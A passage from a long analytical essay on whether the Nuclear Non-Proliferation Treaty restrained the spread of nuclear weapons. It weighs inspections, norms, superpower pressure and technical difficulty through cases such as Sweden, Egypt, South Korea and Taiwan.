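Inspectors must have had little chance of detecting nuclear work at an undeclared site until the reforms that followed the discovery of Iraq's program.

Safeguards also covered less than the treaty's text suggests. According to Kaplow, only 55 percent of members had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force in 1995. The figure had reached 87 percent by 2010, but some of those agreements came with a small quantities protocol, which reduces what a state with little nuclear material has to declare and limits inspectors' access. Until the IAEA revised the protocol in 2005, inspectors had no way to check that a state had so little. Saudi Arabia had no agreement in force until 2008, 20 years after it joined, and that agreement allowed only limited access.

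No state is known to have used a small quantities protocol to hide a weapons program. Inspecting declared sites made cheating harder in one respect, since a government that couldn't safely divert material from its declared plants had to build hidden ones, which takes longer and gives foreign intelligence agencies more to find. Inspections and spying probably work best together. *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control design, makes the general point that when a weapon looks just like its civilian counterpart, catching violations takes intelligence collection or intrusive inspections.

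The treaty has no court or automatic penalty, so C is uncertain, but an uncertain cost can still deter. If a government sees an even chance of losing 40 or nothing, its expected loss is 20, the same as in the example above. But the size of that loss depends on other governments. *Durable institution under fire*, an article on how the treaty might fare among several competing great powers, attributes its success to enforcement, wide membership, adaptability and fairness. It also says the United States and the Soviet Union did much to sustain all four. If C came mostly from two superpowers that disliked proliferation for their own reasons, the treaty may have added little to it.

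A government that finds secret cheating too risky can use its right to withdraw from the treaty, though announcing this reveals much of what a secret program would hide. Withdrawal is more useful the closer a country can get to a weapon before leaving. A government starting from nothing would be exposed for years after it left, while one that had already built a large enrichment industry under inspection, as the treaty allows, could leave with much of the work done.

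## The view that a norm against the bomb did the work

Besides using inspections and penalties to deter governments that want a bomb, the treaty could have led fewer governments to want one. Some scholars think that between the 1950s and the 1990s the bomb went from marking a state as a great power to marking it as an outlaw, and that leaders gave up weapons programs partly for this reason. They call such a shared idea of how a respectable state behaves a norm. But a norm can exist without a treaty, so even if this one restrained governments, the NPT may not deserve the credit.

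### Three reasons to build a bomb or go without

The political scientist Scott Sagan gave the best-known statement of the idea in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996). The paper compares three explanations of nuclear choices, each implying a different purpose for the treaty.

| | Security | Domestic politics | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a state builds | A rival threatens it and no ally can be trusted to protect it | Scientists, officers or politicians gain from a program | Leaders think a modern great power should have a bomb |
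| Why a state stops | The threat fades or an ally offers protection | A new government takes over, or the program's backers lose influence | The bomb comes to look illegitimate |
| What the NPT does | Reassures a state that its neighbors are unarmed | Gives the bomb's opponents at home jobs, allies and arguments | Defines how a respectable state behaves |

Sagan thinks each explanation fits some countries and fails for others. The security explanation fits India poorly. China, which had beaten India in a war in 1962, tested a bomb in 1964. A government acting on fear alone would have rushed to build its own bomb or looked hard for a nuclear-armed protector. India did neither, and tested a device only in 1974, when Indira Gandhi's government was deeply unpopular. Her defense minister learned of the test ten days beforehand. Her support rose by a third in the month after the test.

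France is Sagan's main example of a country that built the bomb for status. French leaders made the key decisions in December 1954 and May 1955, before the 1956 Suez crisis that people usually credit for the French bomb. West Germany, Italy and several other European countries faced the same Soviet army and had similar reasons to doubt American protection, but did not build nuclear weapons. In Sagan's view, France differed because its leaders saw the bomb as a way to regain the rank they were losing along with their empire.

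He contrasts this with Ukraine in the 1990s. Ukrainian support for keeping the Soviet warheads rose from 18 percent in May 1992 to as much as 45 percent in the summer of 1993, yet parliament voted in November 1994 to join the NPT. Sagan argues that because of the treaty, a nuclear Ukraine would have been in the company of Iraq and North Korea rather than France and China. In his account, the treaty also made joint Western threats of sanctions more credible, and it let Ukrainians take American money for dismantling the warheads as help in keeping a commitment, without feeling that they were selling their weapons.

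Most of this works through economic pressure, so it's hard to say how much the norm added. Sagan himself accepts that the security explanation fits the largest number of states that have built or sought the bomb.

### How a norm might change a policy

Rublee (2009), in *Nonproliferation Norms*, tried to specify more exactly how a norm changes what governments do. She studied Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany using three mechanisms from social psychology. In *persuasion*, leaders stop wanting the bomb. In *social conformity*, they want it as much as before but go without it to win approval or avoid disapproval. In *identification*, they follow the example of a state that matters to them.

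Persuasion, conformity and identification with an ally would all produce the same speeches, so telling them apart takes other evidence. In private papers, persuaded officials should still argue against the bomb, while conforming officials would set out its advantages and then worry about foreign reactions. Officials who identify with an ally would ask what the ally does. It would also help to see what happened if disapproval of the bomb vanished, since a conforming government would then reconsider and a persuaded one would not.

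Social conformity is close to ordinary deterrence, because disapproval is another penalty for cheating. Persuasion is the more distinctive claim, because a persuaded government would value the bomb itself less and would comply even if nobody was inspecting.

### Sweden

Sweden began studying nuclear weapons within weeks of Hiroshima. According to the historian Thomas Jonter's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (2019), the government designed its civilian nuclear program so that it could also serve a military one. A state-controlled company built heavy-water reactors, which run on natural uranium and can produce plutonium fit for weapons. The defense research agency worked on the weapons and aimed for 100 of them. In 1955 it concluded that Sweden could build a bomb once it had the plutonium.

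Tage Erlander, prime minister from 1946 to 1969, at first favored a Swedish bomb. But his Social Democratic Party was split, and its women's federation threatened to oppose him in public. In 1956 he persuaded the party to put off the decision. In 1958 parliament funded research on protecting Sweden against nuclear attack, which partly served as a cover for the agency's scientists to go on studying weapon designs and costs.

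Swedish public opinion turned against the bomb while Erlander waited. In 1957, 40 percent of Swedes wanted the bomb and 36 percent opposed it. By 1965, 17 percent wanted it and 69 percent opposed it. Erlander began to have doubts in 1957, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister that a bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable. The armed forces also became less enthusiastic. The army and navy expected most of the money to go to the air force, which was worried about paying for a new fighter.

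The United States pushed in the same direction. It cut the price of enriched uranium, which made light-water reactors cheaper to run than the heavy-water reactors that suited a weapons program, and it required buyers to promise not to use the fuel for bombs. Swedish officers also came to believe that American nuclear weapons protected Sweden. Wennstrom, in the British magazine The Spectator, attributes Sweden's decision partly to an American promise of protection, but Jonter found no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedes it was prepared to help them.

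All of this was well under way before governments began negotiating the NPT's text in the mid-1960s. *Sweden Without the Bomb* (Cole 1994), a RAND study, also dates the retreat to the mid-1960s and describes joining the treaty as formalizing that retreat. So the treaty didn't start Sweden's reversal.

The norm has a better claim to explaining Sweden's decision not to build a bomb, though a modest one. In *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, Jonter (2010) included stronger international norms among the reasons for the reversal, but his 2019 article gives nearly the same list without them. Sweden was also helping to create the norm, and urging others to disarm would have made it awkward for it to build a bomb itself. It proposed a halt to nuclear tests in 1957, joined the Geneva disarmament talks in 1962 and, as Jonter has shown elsewhere, put great political effort into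 the legal framework against proliferation while reversing its own plans.

Signing the treaty in August 1968 probably did settle a decision that Erlander had postponed for twelve years. In 1959 a party committee had advised waiting until at least the mid-1960s, when international developments would show whether Sweden could be safe without nuclear arms. A treaty that kept Sweden's neighbors from getting such arms was the sort of development the committee had in mind.

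### Egypt

The order of events in Egypt is harder to establish, because accounts disagree about when Egypt gave up.

In December 1960, after reports of a secret Israeli reactor, President Gamal Abdel Nasser warned that Egypt would get a bomb if Israel did. According to *Egypt's Nuclear Deal with Russia* (2018), from Israel's BESA Center, his scientific adviser Salah Hedayat wanted a reactor to make plutonium and a plant to extract it. The Soviet Union helped set up laboratories for handling spent fuel in 1964, and in 1965 Egypt invited bids for a large reactor, officially to desalinate seawater. Hedayat confirmed in 1995 that there had been a military program. Gregory (1995) adds that Egypt reportedly asked the Soviet Union for nuclear arms in 1965 and 1967.

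Egypt signed the NPT in 1968. JTA's *Egypt Has Shown No Inclination to Enter Nuclear Race, Says Monitor Correspondent* describes a newspaper correspondent's report from Cairo that officials considered the estimated $400 million cost of a weapons program prohibitive and were relying on the great powers for protection. These are reasons of money and security. Israel stayed out of the treaty, and Egypt did not ratify it until 1981.

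Etel Solingen dates Egypt's reversal to 1971. NTI's country profile *Egypt* dates the halt in its nuclear efforts to 1973, and *Egypt's Nuclear Dilemma*, from the Israeli institute INSS, dates the strategic decision to 1981, the year Egypt ratified the treaty. If either of the earlier dates is right, Egypt stopped after signing but years before it had to accept inspections under the treaty, and ratification recorded a choice it had already made. If 1981 is right, joining the treaty was itself the choice.

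Either way, Egypt seems to have ratified in 1981 for the sake of electricity. The United States had toughened its terms for nuclear cooperation in the late 1970s, and according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Egypt*, the government ratified solely to get a nuclear power program. Selim's *Egypt* counts eight reactors in President Anwar Sadat's plans. American diplomacy mattered too, and *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, a book review from the Arms Control Association, names Egypt among the countries that Washington worked to bring into the treaty.

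The norm may better explain why Egypt did not build a bomb afterwards. As Potter summarizes her findings, Rublee thinks the NPT changed how Egyptian officials valued the bomb and created commitments that became established in government offices and budgets. Building a bomb would also wreck Egypt's campaign for nuclear disarmament in the Middle East and inspection of Israel's facilities, which MEMRI's *Egypt Rethinks Its Nuclear Program* describes as a cornerstone of Egyptian diplomacy.

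But this looks more like conformity than persuasion. NTI's *Egypt Nuclear Overview* cites studies suggesting that nuclear weapons remain popular among the Egyptian public, military elites and former officials, although most experts think a new program is unlikely.

### Whether the norm came before the treaty

In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt, whose work Potter reviews, see this as the point when a weak norm began to form. They count 36 states that have had nuclear weapons activities, and find that the share of all states with such activities fell after 1960. They argue that states that became independent later learned from the start that a good member of the world community was non-nuclear. In their view, the norm affected older states less because those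 states had learned that any state could arm as it liked.

The falling share is weaker evidence than it looks, because dozens of colonies became independent in those years and few of them could have built a bomb. Adding them to the total lowers the share even if no government changed its mind. At least one government that accepted the resolution also cannot have taken it very seriously, since Egypt reportedly asked for Soviet nuclear arms only four years later.

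Testing a bomb brought prestige in the 1960s and condemnation by the 1990s, a change Sagan attributes to the NPT regime. He adds that the norm could not have taken hold without the backing of the most powerful states, which expected to benefit from it. India's test falls between prestige and condemnation. The government claimed it was peaceful, which suggests that a plain weapons test had become harder to defend, yet 90 percent of the Indians who had heard of the test told pollsters they were proud of it.

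The two accounts fit together fairly well. Governments such as Sweden's and Ireland's already disapproved of the bomb's spread and helped bring about a treaty against it, which made that disapproval easier to act on. Unlike the Irish resolution, the NPT had members, inspectors and a cutoff date, so after 1970 anyone could say which states were breaking the rule, and a country in Ukraine's position had no respectable way to keep nuclear weapons. If this is right, some of the norm would have existed without the treaty, but it would have been vaguer and easier to ignore.

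### Why leaders' words are weak evidence

A leader who gives up the bomb because it costs too much, or because an ally objects, loses nothing by saying that he did it for world peace. Sagan makes a similar complaint about the security explanation, that officials like to claim their choices served the nation's safety, and scholars who start from a decision can usually find a threat that "must" have caused it. Scholars can just as easily work backward from a decision to a norm.

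Others doubt that norms have much effect on their own. Thirteen country studies in a project that Potter helped lead found little evidence that norms by themselves explain much of why some states sought the bomb and others did not. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* (Farago, 2025) compared several cases and concluded that norms and domestic politics matter but depend on underlying security concerns.

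Private records are better evidence than speeches, and Erlander's 1961 remark is a good example because he made it to a colleague before the treaty existed. But he gave a security reason, that a bomb would leave Sweden less safe. Potter heard something similar from the treaty's newer members. After the main nuclear exporters exempted India in 2008 from their ban on sales to countries without full inspections, several officials told him privately that their governments would have hesitated to join had they foreseen the exemption. They seem to have thought of membership as a bargain.

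Concern for a norm is also harder to fake when a government gives something up for it. In January 1995 the Clinton administration dropped its demand for a right to leave the planned nuclear test ban after ten years, although Pentagon officials called it necessary for American security. According to Sagan, senior officials feared that non-nuclear states would think the demand illegitimate and refuse to extend the NPT. The sacrifice was small, but no military threat explains it.

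### Whether the norm is weakening

In *Is Nuclear Proliferation Back?* (Project Syndicate, 2024), the political scientist Joseph Nye wrote that some countries were having second thoughts about nonproliferation after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because they wondered whether Russia would have attacked if Ukraine had kept its warheads.

The doubts have reached American allies. Polls have shown for years that most South Koreans favor a national bomb. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that Poland should look into options involving nuclear weapons. Wennstrom writes that Sweden could leave the NPT and draw on its old blueprints and its uranium. The main hurdle he names is the lack of plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Ukrainian hawks in the early 1990s were more defensive, and many felt they had to argue for keeping warheads only until Ukraine found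 other protection. One columnist is weak evidence, but how apologetic a bomb's advocates sound is a fair measure of a norm's strength. Farago warns Washington not to rely on norms alone to restrain allies that face growing nuclear threats.

The treaty's meetings are a poor guide to whether states believe in the norm. Potter, who attended them, remembered heartfelt praise in 1995 and perfunctory participation by 2005, though he called this impression unscientific. *Disrupting Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) analyzes the review process as a ritual, and people can keep up a ritual after they stop believing in it.

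Polls are also imperfect evidence because public feeling about nuclear weapons can change quickly in either direction, as the Ukrainian and Swedish figures show. Public feeling doesn't determine policy either. Most South Korean voters want a bomb, but their government hasn't built one, so public disapproval can't be what holds it back. The more likely reason is its alliance with the United States and what it would lose by defying Washington.

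## The view that superpower pressure and protection did the work

South Korea's dependence on Washington fits the broader view that the United States and the Soviet Union kept the bomb from spreading by protecting their allies and threatening to abandon any that tried to build one. In this view, the treaty was one of several tools they used.

In *Forum on "The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime"* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), the historian Francis Gavin writes that the superpowers cooperated because both wanted to keep the bomb from friends as well as enemies. Diplomats usually say instead that the non-nuclear states gave up the bomb in return for nuclear energy and eventual disarmament. The forum discusses archival research that casts doubt on the diplomats' account, and Gavin adds that it isn't clear either superpower took its promises on energy and disarmament very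 seriously.

### A bargain between rivals

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman model this idea as a mathematical game in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Two superpowers each decide whether to let their allies build the bomb or take on the burden of stopping them. Most other states would give up the bomb voluntarily if everyone else did, but a few "spoilers" want one regardless, so someone has to coerce them.

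A superpower that lets its allies arm gains strength against its rival. But it loses influence over those allies, who need its protection less, and the rival can respond by letting its own allies arm. In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that a superpower gains 3 points by letting its allies arm and its rival loses 3, that the superpower loses 4 points through its reduced influence, and that it would lose 2 points by restraining its allies. The first number in each cell is the American result and the second is the Soviet one.

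| | Soviet Union restrains its allies | Soviet Union lets them arm |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains its allies | −2, −2 | −5, −1 |
| United States lets them arm | −1, −5 | −4, −4 |

Each superpower does better by letting its own allies arm, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to having both sides' allies arm. Each will therefore restrain its allies only while it expects its rival to do the same and to retaliate if it stops.

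The rest of the theory follows from changing the payoffs. If losing influence lowers a superpower's payoff by only 1, both superpowers do better when both let their allies arm, at −1 each. Coe and Vaynman think both saw advantages in letting allies arm until well into the 1960s, when France and China showed how troublesome a nuclear-armed ally could be. If so many states want the bomb that restraining them lowers the payoff by 5, mutual restraint is not worthwhile even when losing influence lowers it by 4. Enforcement is therefore worthwhile only if most states comply without it.

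The theory predicts that both superpowers will oppose any new nuclear state, including a friendly one, and that neither will help a state the other is trying to stop. Coe and Vaynman compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or to comply with it. In Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), a set of reviews of a book on American policy, Coe reports that after the mid-1960s the United States opposed any state getting the bomb, even one it only suspected of being interested. He and Vaynman infer that the regime substantially reduced proliferation. Their data are better evidence of what the superpowers did than of what other states would have done if left alone.

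American records show that officials reasoned much as the model assumes. President Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with a bomb. After China's 1964 test, President Johnson's committee, led by Roswell Gilpatric, concluded that the United States could stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but only with Soviet cooperation. Washington later feared that a South Korean bomb would lead the Soviet Union or China to give one to North Korea.

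In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes the model's account of why the superpowers changed their minds. He argues that the main cause was the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States. Sharing nuclear weapons with allies had been tolerable while America was safe from attack, but became reckless once it was not. He also thinks that Moscow cared far more about West Germany than about China. In the same forum, Julia Macdonald objects that the theory requires two superpowers, yet the regime has survived with only one since 1991. Either one superpower could enforce the rule alone, or by then something else was helping to sustain it.

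### The Soviet contribution

The Soviet Union kept tighter control over its allies after its mistake of helping China's nuclear program. It promised China a sample bomb in 1957, then canceled the offer in 1959 and withdrew its experts in 1960, but by then China had learned a good deal. It later supplied reactor fuel to Eastern Europe and took back the spent fuel, which contains plutonium. Egypt reportedly asked the Soviet Union for nuclear arms in the 1960s but got none.

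Moscow also acted against countries outside its camp. In August 1977 it told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American and other Western governments confronted South Africa, and no test took place. In 1985 the Soviet Union made NPT membership a condition for selling North Korea power reactors. North Korea joined and became one of the treaty's most troublesome members, so Soviet pressure could get a country to sign the treaty without restraining it.

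The Soviet Union was more concerned about West Germany than about India or Pakistan. Nuti quotes a Soviet diplomat at the UN who said that "the treaty is directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. In the late 1960s Moscow objected to India's criticism of the treaty because it might encourage West Germany to hold out against signing. By the time India tested a nuclear device in 1974, West Germany had signed, and the Soviet Union did not criticize the test.

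Washington made similar exceptions. According to CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation*, Henry Kissinger and other officials tacitly accepted Israel's undeclared bomb to keep a regional partner. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's program but would "set that aside for the time being". American officials settled for asking Israel, Pakistan, and South Africa not to test or announce their weapons.

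### Protection and the threat to withdraw it

Gavin calls the whole American effort "strategies of inhibition", which included legal measures such as the NPT, coercive ones such as sanctions, and assurance through alliances. Macdonald worries that this category may cover too much. If treaties, reactor sales, troops abroad and even sharing nuclear weapons with allies all count as nonproliferation, it's hard to say what would count against the theory.

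Gavin also points out that extending a nuclear umbrella required the United States to have more nuclear weapons. If umbrellas were the main cause of nuclear restraint, the disarmament that Article VI calls for might make some allies more likely to want a bomb.

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have tried to specify when protection stops an ally from building the bomb. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs 2014) and the book *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016), they argue that a state builds the bomb only if it has both the wish and the chance. It has the wish if it faces a grave threat that neither its own army nor an ally can handle. Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister in the early 1980s, explained why his country did not build one: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." A state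 has the chance if its enemies can't easily destroy its program before it succeeds, because the state is strong or an ally shields it.

Protection therefore has two opposing effects on an ally. It reduces the ally's wish for a bomb, but it can also improve its chance of getting one, since an enemy will hesitate to attack a country that the United States might defend. The risk of proliferation is greatest when the protector offers enough support to discourage an attack but not enough to remove the ally's fear. Pakistan in the 1980s had American backing against the Soviet Union but no dependable protection against India. Threats of abandonment should work best on weak allies that would be exposed without their protector, while stronger ones may need extra reassurance. Gene Gerzhoy's research on West Germany suggests that threats could work on a fairly strong ally too.

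Testing this view requires deciding which states had a reliable ally. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix* (Monteiro and Debs 2014) counts a superpower as an ally if the state could expect its support, even if the superpower had tried to calm earlier crises. It counts other nuclear powers only if they had taken the state's side in a crisis against the same enemy. These rules are sensible, but it is hard to judge what support a government could expect, and researchers may call a guarantee weak just because the state later built a bomb.

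In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Bleek and Lorber tested the effect of security guarantees statistically across many countries and examined South Korea in detail from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that guarantees reduced recipients' tendency to seek nuclear weapons. The result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but this doesn't indicate how large the reduction was. The political scientist Neil Narang similarly found that non-nuclear states with more precise and institutionalized alliances spent less on defense and were less likely to pursue a bomb.

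Kaplow found that members with nuclear-armed allies were more likely to have weapons programs, which may be compatible with these results because a simple pact may be worth much less than a detailed one. Guarantees could also look more effective than they are if protectors promised help only to allies that had already renounced the bomb.

Hal Brands, another historian in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, asks how much of the effect came from the promise and how much from the American troops who made it believable.

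### Sanctions that nobody had to impose

Nicholas Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), reviewed in Saunders and colleagues, attributes much of the restraint to American sanctions, even though by his count they succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases (about 14 percent) once a weapons program had started.

But those 22 cases leave out the governments that never started a program because they expected to be punished for it, so they may understate the effect of sanctions. Miller argues that the threat of sanctions works if it is credible and the country depends heavily on the United States for trade, aid or troops. The threat became credible in the mid-1970s, after India's test, when Congress passed laws requiring the government to cut aid to countries that took certain steps toward a bomb. In terms of the earlier model, the laws raised C, the cost of discovery, and made it more certain.

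If he is right, states that depended on the United States should have become less likely to start weapons programs after 1976, and the states that still started them should have been less dependent or very determined. He found roughly this. South Korea and Taiwan had started before the laws existed, when they had little reason to expect punishment, and both gave way under American pressure. Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea depended less on the United States, so American sanctions alone had less effect on them.

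Miller's statistical results were similar whether or not he took account of each state's NPT membership. That helps separate the effect of American pressure from that of a state's own membership, but not from that of the treaty's existence. Matthew Fuhrmann points out in the same roundtable that the treaty entered into force in 1970, only six years before Miller's dividing line, so a test for the effect of one change will partly measure the effect of the other. The supplier states were also tightening their export controls in the mid-1970s. With so few weapons programs to study, statistics can't easily separate the effects of changes that came so close together.

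### South Korea

In 1969 President Nixon announced that Asian allies would have to do more for their own defense, and by 1971 he had withdrawn about 20,000 of roughly 60,000 American troops from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee responded with a secret nuclear weapons program. South Korea had signed the NPT in 1968 but had not ratified it. It negotiated with France for a plant to extract plutonium from spent fuel, and with Canada for a reactor.

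After India's test in 1974, American officials began to look more closely at purchases like these. By early 1975 they had concluded that South Korea was in the first stages of a weapons program and might have a limited capability within ten years. The United States and Canada pressed South Korea to ratify the treaty, and Canada made ratification a condition of its reactor sale. South Korea ratified in April 1975.

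But Park kept the French contract. The NPT allowed it, so Washington had to demand more than the treaty required. In August 1975 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger warned Park that a weapons program would endanger the alliance, and Park assured him that South Korea would honor the NPT. American officials also held up financing for South Korea's second power reactor. In December the American ambassador warned that the wider partnership was at stake. South Korea canceled the French contract in January 1976.

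Some related research continued. In 1977 President Carter planned to withdraw the remaining American ground troops, but he suspended the withdrawal in 1979. Park was assassinated that October by his intelligence chief, and General Chun Doo-hwan then seized power. Chun needed American acceptance and wound down what was left of the program. In 1981 President Reagan assured him that the troops would stay.

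South Korea is a useful test because its main enemy stayed the same while American protection varied. Its nuclear weapons program began when some American troops left, continued after the country ratified the treaty, and ended after a new American president promised to keep the remaining troops there. This timing fits changes in the alliance better than changes in treaty status.

### Taiwan

Taiwan started its weapons program after China's 1964 test. Its government, which still held China's seat at the UN, signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in January 1970, so it was a member from the day the treaty took effect. By then it was already acquiring a research reactor from Canada, similar to the one that made the plutonium for India's device. Taiwan's reactor started up in 1973.

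Taiwan lost its UN seat in 1971 and then its membership of the IAEA. It said it would still keep to the NPT, and inspectors continued to visit under an arrangement that included the United States. In 1973 American officials blocked it from buying a plutonium plant from a West German company. In 1976 they suspected that it was secretly preparing to extract plutonium, and in September Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that it would not do so. In 1977 the Americans demanded that Taiwan make changes at the research institute and stop the reactor while they settled the matter. Taiwan depended on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel, and it still had an American defense treaty.

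That defense treaty lapsed at the start of 1980, after Washington recognized the government in Beijing. Taiwan's scientists resumed weapons-related work during the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director and a longtime CIA informant, fled to the United States with evidence of new work on plutonium. American officials insisted that the work stop, and within weeks Taiwan permanently shut down the reactor.

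Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970. Inspections hindered its nuclear weapons program and helped to arouse suspicion, but a spy provided the decisive evidence in 1988. Taiwan stopped because it could not risk losing American support.

### Whether the pressure needed a treaty

In both countries American pressure explains the outcome better than treaty membership does. Washington could have applied that pressure without a treaty, since its main levers were troops, loans, weapons and fuel. Kennedy tried to talk France out of its bomb and pressed Israel about its reactor years before the NPT existed. The treaty's entry into force did not guarantee pressure either. Nixon seemed fairly indifferent to proliferation from 1969 to 1973, and only India's test put the issue back at the top of the American agenda.

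Before the treaty, Kennedy pressed both France and Israel, and neither gave way. France was hard to threaten, and it could reasonably object that the United States was demanding something it refused to do itself and had not asked of Britain. The NPT kept this inequality but limited the exception to five states and applied the same rule to everyone else. A South Korean president who gave in to his American protector could then say he was keeping a promise that West Germany had also made.

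The Soviet Union also had a reason to insist on a general rule because, as Coe notes, it would not have helped enforce a policy that let only America's friends have the bomb. A private deal between the superpowers could not have assured the many states willing to renounce the bomb that the others would do the same, though the superpowers could perhaps have agreed on a universal ban that way, and they did keep some of their cooperation secret. If these states' compliance makes enforcement feasible, the treaty helped the pressure work and was not only a cover for it.

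Superpower pressure also helps explain which states joined. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, attributes much of the regime's growth to decades of American persuasion. In her account, states closely tied to the American-led order tended to join nonproliferation agreements quickly and with little prompting, while others required more effort, including visits by senior officials, rewards and threats. The superpowers had used both bribes and threats on their own clients from the start.

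Some states joined the treaty because a superpower wanted them to, so a signature doesn't prove that a government had already given up the idea of a bomb. This complicates the skeptics' argument that members selected themselves. Ties to Washington also complicate the optimists' argument, because they may have made states more likely both to join and to stay unarmed.

American pressure doesn't explain every case that people credit to it. Dalton (2026) lists Sweden among the partners whose ambitions the United States helped to restrain, but Swedish politicians and officers had turned against the bomb partly for their own reasons. Israel, South Africa and Pakistan built the bomb as informal American allies, according to *US alliance dynamics and nuclear proliferation in the Cold War*, a review of Alexander Lanoszka's book. None of the three had a firm promise of nuclear protection, which fits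 Debs and Monteiro's theory better than one based on American disapproval alone.

The influence of the superpowers and that of the treaty may now be separating. Perry World House's *The Future of Extended Deterrence with South Korea* notes that the Trump administration's 2026 defense strategy gives South Korea primary responsibility for deterring the North, with "more limited U.S. support". Some officials and analysts in Washington have begun to argue for letting friendly countries have the bomb. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes Russia and China as obstructing sanctions they once supported. Yet South Korea's obligations under the NPT have not changed.

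In *Original Version of My Foreign Affairs Essay on South Korean Nuclearization*, Robert Kelly (2025) thinks American opposition is probably the main reason South Korea is still in the treaty. In the 2023 Washington Declaration, the United States renewed its promise of protection and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. If Kelly is right, that commitment should weaken as American protection and opposition do. If South Korea stays unarmed after both have faded, the treaty and the norm will deserve more credit than South Korea's history in the 1970s suggests.

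## The view that the bomb was too hard to build

American pressure worked on South Korea and Taiwan partly because neither had got very far toward a bomb. South Korea was still trying to buy its plutonium plant when the United States stepped in. Some scholars think nuclear weapons have spread slowly mainly because they are hard to make. If most governments could not have built a bomb, their promises and alliances matter less in explaining why they didn't.

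If states went without the bomb because it was too hard to build, the NPT would deserve less credit for their restraint, though perhaps still some. Some of the difficulty comes from exporters who refuse to sell and from the need to work in secret, and the treaty contributes to both.

### What a program needs

A weapons program needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, a design that works, and an organization that can deliver both. The material usually takes longest. Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), notes that specialists generally consider obtaining it the "hardest" step. Matthew Fuhrmann writes in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, that a country with a plant for making such material may be only a few months from a bomb.

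The hard part is getting such a plant to work. Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), points out that the designs for many of these plants are secret and that engineers learn to run them by trial and error, and often fail. The government also has to pay for the supporting industry and train specialists while other governments use diplomacy, sanctions and occasionally air strikes to stop it.

### Why later programs did worse

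Hymans found that later bomb programs took longer than earlier ones, even though nuclear know-how spreads over time. He counts 17 governments that firmly decided to build a bomb, leaving out those he thinks only explored the idea, such as Sweden and even Taiwan. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that have started since, only three succeeded, in about 17 years on average.

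| Country | Start | Result in Hymans's count | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | Gave up after 33 years | Made almost no progress |
| South Korea | 1970 | Gave up after 8 years | American pressure |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Bomb after 18 years | Chinese help, including a bomb design |
| South Africa | 1974 | Bomb after 5 years | Not on Kroenig's list of countries with sensitive foreign help |
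| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Gave up after 13 years | Many scientists left for the West |
| Brazil | 1978 | Gave up after 12 years | Return to civilian rule |
| North Korea | 1980 | Bomb after 29 years | Pakistani help with enrichment |
| Iraq | 1982 | Gave up after 9 years | Defeat in the Gulf War |
| Iran | 1985 | Unresolved when he wrote | |
| Syria | 2001 | Gave up after 6 years | Israeli air strike on a suspected reactor |

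The 17-year average combines three very different cases. South Africa was faster than Britain or France, and Hymans gets 29 years for North Korea only because he treats its 2006 test as a failure and counts to its next one in 2009.

Hymans's *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) argues that a lack of money can't explain the slowdown, because the countries that failed were on average richer when they started than those that succeeded. Inexperience can't explain it either, because the American, Soviet and British projects began when nuclear engineering barely existed, while nearly all the later ones started in countries that had run a research reactor for years.

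His own explanation is political meddling. Bomb projects go well when leaders let scientists and engineers make the technical decisions, and a strong professional civil service makes it harder for leaders to interfere. A ruler who governs through personal loyalty can easily overrule the experts and promote flatterers, and the more he wants a bomb, the more likely he is to interfere. Most of the early projects were in countries with strong civil services, unlike most of the later ones.

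China looks like an exception, since it was poor, isolated and under Mao's rule when it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting. Hymans credits the project's head, General Nie Rongzhen, who valued expertise above political reliability and beat his original target by three years. On its original schedule, the project would have run into the Cultural Revolution of 1966, when China's leading nuclear scientists were sent to work on farms.

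Yugoslavia is closer to Hymans's usual pattern. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2013) review of his book, Tito ordered his generals to build a bomb after India's 1974 test, but they never produced one. Thousands of the country's scientists and engineers had left for better careers in the West, where many had trained. Hymans thinks this kind of scientific exchange, which Article IV of the NPT encourages, hinders weapons programs more often than people realize. It can also help them, as when A. Q. Khan learned about enrichment at a European company before he worked on Pakistan's bomb.

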